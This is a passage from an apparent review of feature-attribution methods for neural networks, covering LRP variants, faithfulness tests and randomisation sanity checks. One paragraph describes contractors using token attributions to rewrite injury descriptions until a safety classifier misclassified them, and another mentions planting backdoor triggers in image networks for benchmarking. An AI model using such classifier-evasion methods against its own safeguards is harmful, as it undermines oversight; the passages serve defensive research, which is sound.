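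Fused attention kernels such as FlashAttention are GPU programs that save memory by computing attention in small blocks, without storing the full matrix of attention weights. Achtibat and colleagues didn't use FlashAttention in their benchmark because LRP and attention rollout need access to those weights. Plain gradients work with fused kernels, whose backward pass recomputes the weights block by block.

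AttnLRP may also be able to use fused attention kernels. In its modified-gradient form, the softmax rule is the ordinary gradient and the product rule halves it. AttnLRP therefore halves the ordinary gradient for the values and quarters it for the queries and keys, because their signal passes through two products. Software can apply these factors outside the kernel. Attention rollout can't use these kernels because it multiplies the attention weights themselves.

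Storing the weights less precisely also saves memory. Achtibat and colleagues used four bits per weight in the linear layers of Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model. They leave open how this rounding affects the relevance scores.

### Access to the weights

A backward pass also requires the model's weights and internal activations. Many companies offer their models only through an interface that accepts a prompt and returns text, sometimes with log probabilities. Nobody outside the company can compute a gradient or an LRP map for such a model, however much computing power they have. Leave-one-out scores are still possible if the interface returns the log probability of a chosen answer. If it returns only text, the user can see whether removing part of the prompt changes the answer, but not how close the answer came to changing.

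A user could compute the map on a similar model with public weights, but the map would explain that model's output. Even with public weights, hardware limits which models people can study. Tan and colleagues, for instance, used relatively small models because of their computing budget.

### Rules for new architectures

Plain gradients work on almost any model without extra programming because the software library already has a derivative for every standard operation, but someone has to write the rules for LRP. According to *Always Keep Your Promises*, the AttnLRP software covers a short list of model families, including Llama, Gemma, Qwen, BERT and GPT-2, and needs a modified copy of each model. It may not work on a new design until someone adapts it.

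DynamicLRP is designed to remove this work by attaching rules to basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, instead of whole layers. New kinds of layer appear often, but they mostly combine the same operations. The system has rules for 47 operations and follows the graph that the library records for computing gradients.

That record doesn't contain everything LRP needs. For example, the derivative of c = a + b is 1 with respect to both inputs, so the library doesn't need to store a or b. But LRP needs both values to divide the relevance of c between them.

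DynamicLRP handles the missing values with a mechanism called a promise. The software postpones the division and continues toward the input until it finds an operation with a stored value. Suppose the library stored the output of an activation function, and the next step only rearranged those numbers to produce a. The software repeats the rearrangement on the stored output to recover a, and recovers b the same way along its own branch. It then divides the relevance and sends each share back through the steps the software has already crossed.

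Residual connections can stall this process. The addition may need a value from an earlier operation, while that operation needs relevance that depends on the addition. The software solves this by reading the value before any relevance reaches that point. Each step belongs to at most one promise's path, which limits the extra work, so the running time grows at the same rate as for an ordinary backward pass. For ViT-B-16, the software made 224 promises in a record of 779 operations.

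The paper tested the coverage of the 47 rules on 15 models for images, text and audio, including Mamba, a language model without attention. The rules covered 31,440 of the 31,465 recorded operations (99.92%) without model-specific code. Of the 25 uncovered operations, 24 were the same splitting operation in Mamba, and one was a weight-normalisation step in a speech model. Both should be easy to add, according to the paper.

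Coverage measures whether a rule exists for each operation, not whether the resulting map is faithful. The researchers tested map quality on only four of the 15 models. Users still have to choose among rules. For ViT-B-16, the researchers set the γ values themselves and blocked relevance from passing through the softmax, imitating settings others had already developed for vision transformers.

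## Do the scores match what the model relies on?

Researchers can test the faithfulness of attribution scores only indirectly. They remove the inputs with the highest scores and record the change in output, or they train a new model without those inputs. They also train models to use a planted cue and check whether the cue receives a high score.

### Deletion and insertion tests

Suppose a review gets a "positive" score of 4, of which *love* contributes 2, *great* 1.5 and *movie* 0.2. One map ranks the words in that order, so deleting them one by one leaves scores of 2, 0.5 and 0.3, an average of 0.93. A second map ranks *movie* first, then *great* and *love*, which gives scores of 3.8, 2.3 and 0.3, an average of 2.13. The first map does better because the score falls faster. Other versions of the test delete the lowest-ranked words first, which should keep the score high for as long as possible,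 or add the highest-ranked words first (an insertion test), which should raise it quickly.

Like other removal methods, these tests may produce text unlike the training data. *This is. I it.* might get a low score because it's gibberish, regardless of which words the model relied on in the original. Replacing words with a mask token or with other words damages the text in a different way. The problem is probably milder for leave-one-out scores, since only one word is missing at a time.

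### Two tests, two winners

You and colleagues ran both kinds of removal on BERT, fine-tuned to classify single sentences from film reviews (the SST data set) and whole reviews (IMDB). They hid one token at a time to get leave-one-out scores and correlated these with each method's scores. They also deleted tokens from the highest score down and from the lowest up. The deletion gap is the difference between the two results, and a larger gap means the map separates important words from unimportant ones better.

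| Method | SST correlation | SST gap | IMDB correlation | IMDB gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

On SST, CP-LRP agrees with leave-one-out much more closely than AttnLRP does, but AttnLRP has a larger deletion gap. Leave-one-out has a smaller gap than either.

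This can happen even if every measurement is accurate. Suppose a classifier adds 4 points if a review contains *great* or *love* (or both) and 1 point if it contains *fun*, so a review with all three words scores 5. Because *great* and *love* are redundant, the leave-one-out scores are 0 for each of them and 1 for *fun*. Deleting words from the highest leave-one-out score to the lowest leaves review scores of 4, 4 and 0. If a map instead gives *great* and *love* 2 each and *fun* 1, deleting words in its order leaves 5, 1 and 0. This average is lower, so the map does better on the deletion test, although its correlation with the leave-one-out scores is −1.

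Leave-one-out measures the effect of removing a single word, while a deletion test measures the effect of removing many together. The two will give different results on texts where several words make the same point, so which version of LRP is more faithful on SST depends on the test. CP-LRP is the better choice for finding out whether one word changed the prediction, at least for this model.

AttnLRP's lead on the deletion gap is also small, at 0.83 against 0.79. You et al. tried using CP-LRP's treatment of attention in some of BERT's 12 layers and AttnLRP's in the others. The gap was 0.68 with CP-LRP's treatment in layers 1 to 8 and 0.95 with it in layers 3 to 12. Compared with that difference, AttnLRP's lead is close to a tie. The correlation with leave-one-out was steadier. It rose from 0.22 to 0.55 when CP-LRP's treatment covered only the last six layers, so most of the disagreement comes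 from AttnLRP's softmax rule in the later half of the network.

On IMDB, CP-LRP and leave-one-out have almost the same correlation, but CP-LRP has the larger gap. Leave-one-out's low gap is partly an artefact, because the deletion test removed blocks of 16 tokens while the leave-one-out scores came from single tokens.

Integrated Gradients did badly on both measures. Its negative gap on IMDB means that deleting its lowest-scoring words hurt the prediction more than deleting its highest-scoring ones. But in the tests of GIM described earlier, it had the best score of any method on one model, Gemma 2 2B.

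### Removing pixels and training again

Hooker and colleagues, in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), tried to eliminate the unfamiliar inputs. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), removes the highest-scoring pixels from every image in the data set and then trains a new network on the altered images. Since the new network has learned from altered images, a drop in its accuracy should mean that the missing pixels carried information. They repeated the training five times for each method and amount of removal to average out chance differences.

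They tested the idea on artificial data in which they knew which inputs carried information. When a ranking put the informative inputs last, accuracy after retraining didn't fall until 75% of the inputs had been removed and only the informative ones were left.

However, the final accuracy comes from a retrained network, while the map explains the original one. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that ROAR is therefore more an indicator of which features matter in the data set. Suppose a classifier recognises horses only by a watermark on the horse photographs. A faithful map highlights the watermark. After ROAR removes it, the new network learns to recognise horses by their shape and is just as accurate, so the faithful map fails the test. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that when several inputs are completely redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed.

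Retraining can also introduce a new cue, the positions of the missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes. If a map outlines a bird precisely, removing the pixels it highlights leaves a bird-shaped hole, which the new network can learn to recognise.

A third difficulty is that ROAR tends to give better results for blurry maps than for fine-grained ones. Neighbouring pixels hold similar information, so a network can often fill in scattered gaps but not one large gap. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), ROAR on small photographs showed no loss of accuracy for Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation until 70% of the pixels were gone. Grad-CAM, which produces coarse maps, was among the best methods. The researchers suspected that smoothness explained part of this.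 When they blurred the maps of another method, InputIBA, it did about as well as Grad-CAM. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports the same persistent bias toward blurry maps in ROAR and a related test, ROAD. A poor ROAR result for a method with fine-grained maps is therefore weak evidence that its scores are wrong.

ROAR also takes a lot of compute. The 2021 experiment used small images for this reason, and retraining a large language model for every method and every amount of removal is infeasible.

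### Planted cues

If researchers plant the cue themselves, they know what a faithful map should show. For instance, they could insert the invented word *zq* into some training reviews and label them all positive. If the trained model then calls negative reviews positive whenever they contain *zq*, the model relies on it, and a faithful map should rank *zq* at the top.

Bastings and colleagues built a protocol of this kind for text classifiers in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021). They wanted to help developers who need to know whether a classifier relies on a lexical shortcut (a word that happens to predict the label) but usually don't know which shortcut to look for. They compared many configurations of the four most popular families of methods, measuring in two ways how well each configuration revealed the planted words. Configurations that earlier work had dismissed as inferior sometimes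 beat those it had recommended. Theoretical arguments for one formula over another, such as those about how to reduce a word's gradient to one number, are therefore a poor guide to which one will find a shortcut.

For images, *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses questions about computer-generated scenes. If a network correctly answers what colour the small cylinder is, the relevant pixels should be those of the cylinder. The paper compares ten methods this way, and some of its results contradict earlier comparisons. The scenes are realistic enough to require a proper vision network, but the test assumes that the network relies on the object it is asked about. If the network gets the answer from other objects in the scene, a faithful map would receive an unfairly low score.

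Both designs measure whether a map highlights a cue that the tester knows about. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied the case where the user doesn't know what to look for. They trained image models on data with planted artefacts, confirmed that the models relied on them, and tested three kinds of explanation, including feature attribution. The explanations were ineffective when the user didn't know the artefact in advance, especially if it wasn't visible as an object, such as a background blur. A heat-map can't easily show reliance on blur, because the blur is everywhere and no group of pixels stands out.

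They also found that feature attribution sometimes wrongly indicated that a model depended on an artefact. This may be the worse failure for a developer, since it could lead them to change a sound model unnecessarily.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this and argues that some explanations may detect unknown cues. It proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation. It describes the earlier work as comparing explanations from models with and without the spurious cue. A developer with a single model has no version without the cue to compare it with, so even a real difference between the explanations could go unnoticed.

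A benchmark by Casper and colleagues (2023) produced the worst results for these methods, though its measure was unusual. They planted a trigger in image networks, so that a small pattern in the picture caused a particular answer. They measured the average distance between each method's map and a mask of the trigger. Most of the 16 methods usually beat a simple edge detector, but only the occlusion method of Zeiler and Fergus consistently beat a blank map. Occlusion covers parts of the image instead of using a backward pass.

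A blank map is hard to beat on this measure. If the trigger covers 5% of the image, a blank map is wrong by 1 on those pixels and right everywhere else, so its average error is 0.05. A map with the value 1 on the trigger and 0.1 everywhere else makes the trigger easy to see, but its average error is 0.095.

### Large language models

For current language models, most of the evidence comes from versions of the deletion test, and recent work shows that these easily go wrong. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) examines a popular "soft" version, which keeps each word's embedding with a probability equal to the word's score rather than removing words in order. A word with a score of 0.9, for example, is kept 90% of the time. The test then measures how close the model's next-token probabilities stay to the original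 ones.

This measure favors methods that assign higher scores overall, because they keep more words. On IMDB, random scores did better than Integrated Gradients, 0.132 to 0.089, because they kept an expected 80 words while Integrated Gradients kept 18.

Huang and Chan correct this by raising every score in a map to the same power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. For example, if two words have scores of 0.81 and 0.09, 45% of them are kept on average. Taking the square roots gives 0.9 and 0.3, which raises the average to 60% without changing the order.

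With the share controlled, random scores came last on average for both models tested, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Integrated Gradients scored 0.504 against 0.427 for random on one model and 0.458 against 0.365 on the other. The advantage over random was less consistent in the reverse test, which removes high-scoring words instead of keeping them. Integrated Gradients beat random on one model (0.864 against 0.779) and tied with it on the other (0.499 each), where the plain gradient did slightly worse than random.

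The advantage over random also appeared mainly when the test kept more than half of the words. Huang and Chan leave open whether the models need that much context to do the task or whether the methods rank the most important words in the wrong order. If the second explanation is right, the usual way of reading a map, looking at the few brightest words, is unreliable.

*ICE* also compares each map's highest-scoring tokens with random ones. It keeps only the 20% of tokens with the highest scores and measures how much of the prediction remains. In its running example, a model gives *a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie* a 78% probability of being positive and an empty text 50%. With only *gorgeous* and *seductive* left, the probability is 72%, so these two words preserve 0.22/0.28, or 79%, of the difference between the full and empty text. It then repeats this with 50 random sets of the same number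 of words. If the map's words preserve more of the difference than 46 of these sets, its win rate is 92%. A map with no information would have a win rate of about 50%.

The study tested attention weights and plain gradients on seven models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four English tasks. When the other tokens were deleted, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and method had a win rate below 50%, and 14 of those 18 used gradients. *ICE* calls all 18 "anti-faithful", which is too strong, because several are within a point or two of 50% and only two are below 40%. For most of them, it is more accurate to say that the map was about as informative as a random choice.

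The result also depends heavily on what replaces the missing tokens. As an alternative to deletion, the study filled the gaps with text from other examples, which keeps the input more natural. For Llama 3.2 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, attention's win rate was 86.4% with deletion but 42.6% with replacement, while gradients won 83.7% and 83.4% of the time. Switching to replacement therefore turned attention's slight lead into a 41-point deficit. On long film reviews, replacement gave most models higher win rates than deletion did. A result that holds under both versions of the test, like the one for gradients here, is much stronger evidence than a high score under one.

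*ICE* also compared faithfulness with human judgement, using the words that people had marked in the sentence-pair data set as the reasons for each answer. Across three models, a map's overlap with those words had almost no correlation with its win rate (below 0.04 in absolute value). This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's advice to keep human labels out of tests of faithfulness. A noisy win rate would also weaken any correlation, so the two qualities may still be related, but the result gives little reason to use one as a stand-in for the other.

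Some researchers still treat plausibility as evidence of faithfulness. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) rates Integrated Gradients as highly faithful on a small sentiment classifier. The criterion was whether the highlighted tokens "plausibly influence" the prediction, and the evidence was that words like *wonderful* and *engaging* scored highly. Those scores are plausible, but they don't show that the model relied on those words.

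Neither *ICE* nor Huang and Chan tested LRP, and *ICE* left out Integrated Gradients for its large models because of its memory requirements. *ICE* did test Integrated Gradients on BERT, where it had a higher sufficiency score than the plain gradient on short sentences (0.492 against 0.394) but a much lower one on full reviews (0.149 against 0.519).

### Which example in the prompt mattered?

Language models can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. An attribution method can then score whole examples instead of single words. *Integrated Gradients Provides Faithful Language Model Attributions for In-Context Learning*, a 2025 workshop paper by Datta, Wang and colleagues, reported that Integrated Gradients reliably captured the influence of individual examples. Later examples generally received higher scores. Methods that don't use gradients show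 the same pattern, so it's more likely to come from the models than from the method.

Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using a form of planted cue. Their prompts contain several examples that fit more than one rule and one example that settles which rule is right. For instance, (7, 3) → 7 and (9, 2) → 9 fit both "take the first number" and "take the larger number", but (4, 8) → 4 fits only "take the first number". If the model then applies the right rule to a new pair, a faithful map should give (4, 8) → 4 the most credit.

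One of the simple methods worked best, and larger models were generally harder to explain with gradient-based methods. The two studies measure different things, since an example can influence an answer without being the one that determines the rule. But Ye and colleagues' result deserves more weight on whether the scores are right, because their design fixes the correct answer in advance. The trend with model size is also worrying, because models in current use are much larger than those tested.

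### Vision transformers

The best recent comparison for vision transformers is in *Playing the Network Backward*, the source of the adapted αβ rule described in the section on relevance propagation. It tested ViT-B/16 on 565 photographs in which people had outlined the object. It measured the share of the attribution that falls inside the outline and ran a pixel deletion test, summarised over the first 20% of removals, where lower is better. The researchers tuned each method that had adjustable settings, and the table shows results for the settings that scored best on the outline measure.

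| Method | Share inside outline | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.411 | 8.08 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.517 | 7.02 |
| LRP with γ rule | 0.644 | 6.64 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 6.43 |
| αβ rule, standard settings | 0.509 | 6.97 |
| αβ rule, adapted | 0.711 | 7.48 |

The LRP methods clearly beat the plain gradient on both measures. But the adaptation that gave the αβ rule the best score on the outlines also worsened its deletion score. When the researchers chose the settings for deletion instead, that score improved to 6.78, still behind AttnLRP. On two convolutional networks, the adapted rule also scored best on the outlines, while ordinary LRP rules scored best on pixel deletion.

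The paper cautions that agreement with an object's outline isn't the same as faithfulness. It suggests that the two can diverge because sharper maps can leave out evidence outside the object that the network uses. Raising the temperature, which spreads relevance over more paths, brought surrounding features back into the map and lowered the share of relevance inside the outline.

For vision transformers, there is reasonable evidence that LRP is better than plain gradients at identifying the pixels that matter. But this evidence comes from images with missing pixels, and a network's reaction to those may be a poor guide to how it treats intact images.

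### Have the maps helped anyone find a fault?

A method can do poorly on benchmarks and still be useful if it leads developers to problems they would have missed. For example, *Playing the Network Backward* cites work by Pahde and colleagues that used attributions to reveal and correct spurious behaviour in image models. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* refers to success stories outside language, which showed that a classifier with excellent test results may not deserve trust.

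For language, the clearest case is *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), by Ziegler and colleagues, who wanted a classifier that would almost never miss a passage describing an injury. Contractors rewrote such passages until the classifier wrongly judged them harmless. Token attribution scores helped guide the contractors by showing which words most affected the classifier's decision. The researchers then trained new classifiers on the successful rewrites. Later classifiers missed fewer of the rewrites aimed at the other classifiers. One researcher also rated ten rewrites per classifier, without knowing which classifier they targeted, and found those aimed at later classifiers somewhat less blatant.

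This use doesn't require the scores to be very faithful. The tool accepted a rewrite only if it fooled the classifier, so a misleading score wasted a contractor's time but couldn't produce a false finding. Anyone with access to the model can use the same safeguard. If a map suggests that a classifier relies on *the*, the developer can change *the* in a hundred texts and check whether the classifier's output changes.

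There are also strong reasons for doubt. The search took a lot of human effort and could only find failures close to an existing passage. Each attribution map describes one input, so it can't show how the model would behave on inputs very different from those the developer already has. A developer might notice the same shortcuts just by reading the model's mistakes on a test set. To test whether the maps help, researchers could give one group of developers attribution maps and another group only the mistakes, then count the real faults each group finds.

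## Can a map look right and say nothing about the model?

An edge detector is a simple program that marks sharp changes of brightness in a picture, without using a neural network or training data. Given a photograph of a bird, it returns the bird's outline, which looks much like an attribution map for the class "bird". *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared edge detection with several attribution methods on the same photographs and found some of the results strikingly similar. Anyone who already believes that the network relies on the bird could take either picture as confirmation.

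They therefore proposed destroying what a network has learned and checking whether its maps change, because a map that stays the same can't be describing what the network learned.

### Random weights and random labels

In one test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down to the input, and computed a new map after each step. For Inception v3, an image classifier, this took 17 steps. In a variant, they randomised a single layer and left the others intact. They compared the new maps with the originals using rank correlation and SSIM, a measure of how similar two pictures look (1 means identical).

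The other test compares the maps of a network trained on the real labels with those of a network trained on shuffled labels. The second network is trained until it reproduces more than 95% of the shuffled labels, which it can do only by memorising them. On new images, it does no better than chance. If a map of a CT scan looks the same after training on random diagnoses, it can't explain how the scan relates to the correct diagnosis.

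The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests because their maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Guided Backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. When the model was trained on random labels, Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) later confirmed in *When Explanations Lie* that a bug in the 2018 code had kept these maps identical even when the randomisation reached the early layers. The failure doesn't depend on the bug, since their own Guided Backpropagation maps stayed the same when they randomised the last layer.

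In the Integrated Gradients and gradient times input maps, the bird remained visible after several steps of randomisation, and the absolute scores kept much of their original ranking. But the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

Both methods multiply a gradient by the input (or by its distance from the baseline), which explains the difference. Suppose a row of four pixels has values 0, 0, 1 and 1, where 0 is the black background, and the gradient is (3, −2, 1, −2) for the trained network and (−1, 4, −2, 3) for the randomised one. Gradient times input gives (0, 0, 1, −2) and (0, 0, −2, 3). If we plot absolute values, both maps show a black background and two bright pixels, with the last one brightest, even though the signs of both pixels' attributions have flipped.

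According to *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022), Sundararajan and Taly replied that Integrated Gradients passes the random-weights test if the comparison keeps the signs of the attributions. The reply is correct about the numbers, but it doesn't help a reader who looks only at which pixels are bright.

The gradient map of a network with random weights can also trace outlines, even without multiplication by the input. Adebayo and colleagues show this for a network that slides one small filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. A one-dimensional version might have the pixels 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, with the end values repeating beyond each side. An untrained filter multiplies the left neighbour by −2, the pixel itself by 0 and the right neighbour by 1. In a uniform area, the result is negative, so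 the ReLU outputs zero. Only the third and fourth positions give a positive result, −2 × 1 + 3 = 1. The gradient for the six pixels is therefore (0, −2, −2, 1, 1, 0), which is non-zero only around the edge.

### Why later layers can stop mattering

Sixt and colleagues ran the random-weights test on a wider range of propagation methods. Most failed, including deep Taylor decomposition, the z⁺ rule, and the αβ rule with its most common settings. On the image network VGG-16, the z⁺ rule produced almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" from the same photograph.

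The z⁺ rule divides each unit's relevance among its positive contributions. For one layer, we can write this division as a matrix with no negative entries, and the whole backward pass is a product of such matrices. Suppose every layer has two units and uses the same matrix:

A = [0.7 0.4; 0.3 0.6]

The semicolon separates the rows. The first unit passes 70% of its relevance to the first unit below and 30% to the second, while the second unit passes 40% and 60% to the same two units. An explanation of "cat" starts with relevance (1, 0), and one of "dog" starts with (0, 1).

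| Layers passed | "Cat" | "Dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) |

Each layer shrinks the difference between the two explanations to 30% of its previous size. After ten layers the difference is about 0.000006 and both explanations are close to (0.571, 0.429), so the starting class no longer affects the map. Randomising the upper layers also has little effect, because the lower layers push any relevance they receive toward the same direction.

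Sixt and colleagues prove that a product of non-negative matrices, even if they differ, approaches a matrix with only one possible output direction, provided that the sequence of matrices converges to a limit in which no column is zero or perpendicular to another. The columns of the first matrix span a cone. Each further matrix mixes these columns in non-negative amounts, so the results stay inside the cone, and the cone narrows. It narrows more slowly in convolutional layers because each filter mixes only nearby positions.

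Negative entries can prevent this. The matrix [2 −1; −1 2] preserves total relevance, but it turns (1, 0) into (2, −1) and then (5, −4), and (0, 1) into (−1, 2) and then (−4, 5). The explanations move apart. They also grow quickly, which fits the finding that the αβ rule avoids the problem only at high settings, where its maps are noisy.

DeepLIFT was the only modified propagation method to pass. It tracks positive and negative contributions separately, but its rule for linear layers mixes them, because negative relevance that passes through a negative weight becomes positive. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, the positive and negative parts became two separate chains of matrices, and DeepLIFT failed like the others.

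They also measured the narrowing directly by starting the backward pass from two random relevance vectors and computing the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The similarity generally reached at least 0.99 for all the modified methods except DeepLIFT, although the αβ rule with α = 5 converged less strongly on VGG-16. On a network with only six layers, the z⁺ rule's median similarity was above 0.999999.

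Basic LRP is not affected, since in these networks it equals gradient times input. The LRP methods for language models described earlier mostly use the epsilon rule, whose matrices also contain negative entries, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. The γ rule approaches the z⁺ rule as γ increases, so using high γ values in many layers should carry the same risk. Combining rules helps only partly. When Sixt and colleagues used the basic rule for the last dense layers of VGG-16 and the αβ rule for the convolutional layers, randomising the weights changed how bright each region was, but not which details stood out within it.

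Guided Backpropagation fails for a different reason. It sets negative signals to zero at every ReLU, so its backward pass isn't a simple matrix product. Nie and colleagues, cited by Sixt and colleagues, found that the method tends to reconstruct the input image.

The problem went unnoticed partly because pictures in standard image collections usually contain one labelled object, so a map that ignores the class still highlights the right one. Ignoring the class may not matter much for some uses. Sixt and colleagues mention brain scans of patients with Alzheimer's disease, where simple local features predict the disease and the scan contains no competing evidence for another class.

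### Is the test itself sound?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the images used in the original tests could have caused some of the failures. A handwritten digit, for example, is the only object in its picture. If a random network already separates the digit from the background, correct maps for the random and trained networks could both highlight the digit, so their similarity could not be used to judge the attribution method.

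Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which a trained network must rely on a part of the image that a random one wouldn't. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit. In another, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the correct object, and the maps clearly differed from those of a random network. They conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer the plain gradient over Guided Backpropagation.

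Yona and Greenfeld's results show that Guided Backpropagation can reveal what a network was trained to look at, but not that it can explain why the network preferred one class to another. They compared different networks, and training can change the early layers, which do affect the method's maps. Sixt and colleagues compared explanations of different classes within one network, where Guided Backpropagation may still give the same map for both classes. Another limitation is that Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye.

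Binder and colleagues object to how the test measures change. Several of them had helped introduce LRP, one of the methods that did poorly on it. On 1,000 photographs, LRP and Guided Backpropagation did worse than the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients when the researchers randomised the weights, but much better when they blurred the highest-scoring regions of each image.

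They trace part of this conflict to SSIM. For two maps A and B, it contains the factor

(2 × covariance + C) / (variance of A + variance of B + C)

where C is a small constant. If both maps have a variance of 1, their covariance is 0.8 and C is 0.01, this factor is 0.80. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is 0.005. A method that ignored the network and returned new random numbers each time would therefore get an almost perfect score. Plain gradients in deep ReLU networks are noisy, so their good results in this test may partly reflect noise.

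The order of randomisation also matters. When only the upper layers are randomised, the lower layers still extract the same features. If those lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no network built on top of them can, and a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to keep their influence. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed into a unit with random weights, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, then by Binder and colleagues' formula the weak group has at most about a 3% chance of matching it.

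Residual connections preserve even more information, because they let it bypass a randomised layer. After Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of the image network ResNet-34, its 1,000 logits still correlated clearly with the original ones. A faithful map should change little here, so a method whose map changes completely is probably flawed.

Binder and colleagues suggest revising the test to measure the change only at inputs to which the lower layers respond, or to exclude whatever passes through the residual connections. Both revisions would make the comparison fairer, but they have to be adapted to each architecture, and the original test was attractive because it worked on any network. They also suggest that randomising from the input upward may be more informative, since it removes the strong activations at their source.

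### What a pass or a fail shows

Passing the test shows that the map depends on the weights in some way. Random noise also passes, so the test is very easy to pass, and it doesn't justify comparing two methods by how much their maps change. Binder and colleagues agree that a map should respond to changes in the model, but want to use the test only to decide whether a method passes or fails.

A failed test is harder to interpret. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) follows Yona and Greenfeld in treating a failure as specific to one combination of method, network and task, where the network's structure alone is enough to produce something that looks like an explanation. That is reasonable when the cause of the failure is unknown. But the matrix argument implies that the z⁺ rule will fail in most deep networks, so users have good reason to distrust its maps as explanations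 of why a network favours one class over another. The maps could still show which low-level features the early layers detect.

Comparing the maps for two different outputs on the same input avoids most of these complications, because the network stays intact and its outputs are known to differ. In Sixt and colleagues' version of this check, the methods that failed produced maps for the true class and a random class that were nearly identical, with an SSIM very close to 1. The other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. Noise in the maps can still improve a method's score, so this check is also better at ruling methods out than at ranking them.

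Many people who use explanations do less than this. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Of these, 38.2% had relied on some kind of sanity check, and 23.5% had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it.

### The same probabilities with different maps

A method can pass every randomisation test and still give a misleading map if it explains the wrong quantity. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) shows this for logits. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same function g(x) of the input to every logit leaves every probability unchanged but changes each logit's gradient by the gradient of g.

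Suppose a classifier has two inputs and two classes, with these logits:

cat = 3x₁

dog = x₁

We now add g(x) = 5x₂ to both. The results for x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 are below, with gradient entries in the order x₁, x₂.

| Quantity | Original | With 5x₂ added |
|---|---|---|
| Cat logit | 3 | 8 |
| Dog logit | 1 | 6 |
| Probability of "cat" | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Gradient of cat logit | (3, 0) | (3, 5) |
| Gradient of cat logit minus dog logit | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
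| Gradient of cat probability | (0.21, 0) | (0.21, 0) |

In the altered classifier, x₂ appears to be the most important input for "cat", although it has no effect on any probability. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero also give (3, 5). Standard training doesn't correct this, because the loss depends only on the probabilities. In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) made such a change to the image network VGG19. Grad-CAM's maps for the logits moved to the top left corner, while its maps for the probabilities stayed the same.

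The gradient (3, 5) correctly describes the cat logit, which rises by 5 for each unit of x₂, but it doesn't explain why the classifier chose "cat" over "dog". The difference between the two logits is a better target score for that question because g cancels out. Log probabilities avoid the problem too. The same applies to language models, whose next-token logits also pass through a softmax.

Deletion tests based on logits can repeat the error. In the altered classifier, setting x₂ to zero lowers the cat logit from 8 to 3, so such a test would count x₂ as important even though the probability stays at 0.88. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring changes in probability or accuracy instead.

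Their argument that logit gradients could be anything doesn't explain why these gradients usually resemble the object. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that a logit can also measure how typical an image is of its class. Its gradient would then show which changes would make the picture a more typical cat, rather than what separates cats from dogs. To test this, they trained networks so that this implicit measure matched the real images more closely. The gradients became clearer and did better as explanations, while training in the opposite direction made them worse. This supports their account of why the maps look good, and is another reason not to treat a good-looking map as evidence about the classifier's decision.

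### An impossibility theorem

Even with the right target score, users may not be able to learn what they want to know from a map. A loan applicant, for example, might take a positive score for income to mean that a higher income would improve their chances. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for a large group of methods this inference can be no better than a guess.

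The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Completeness means that the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients meets both conditions, as does SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values.

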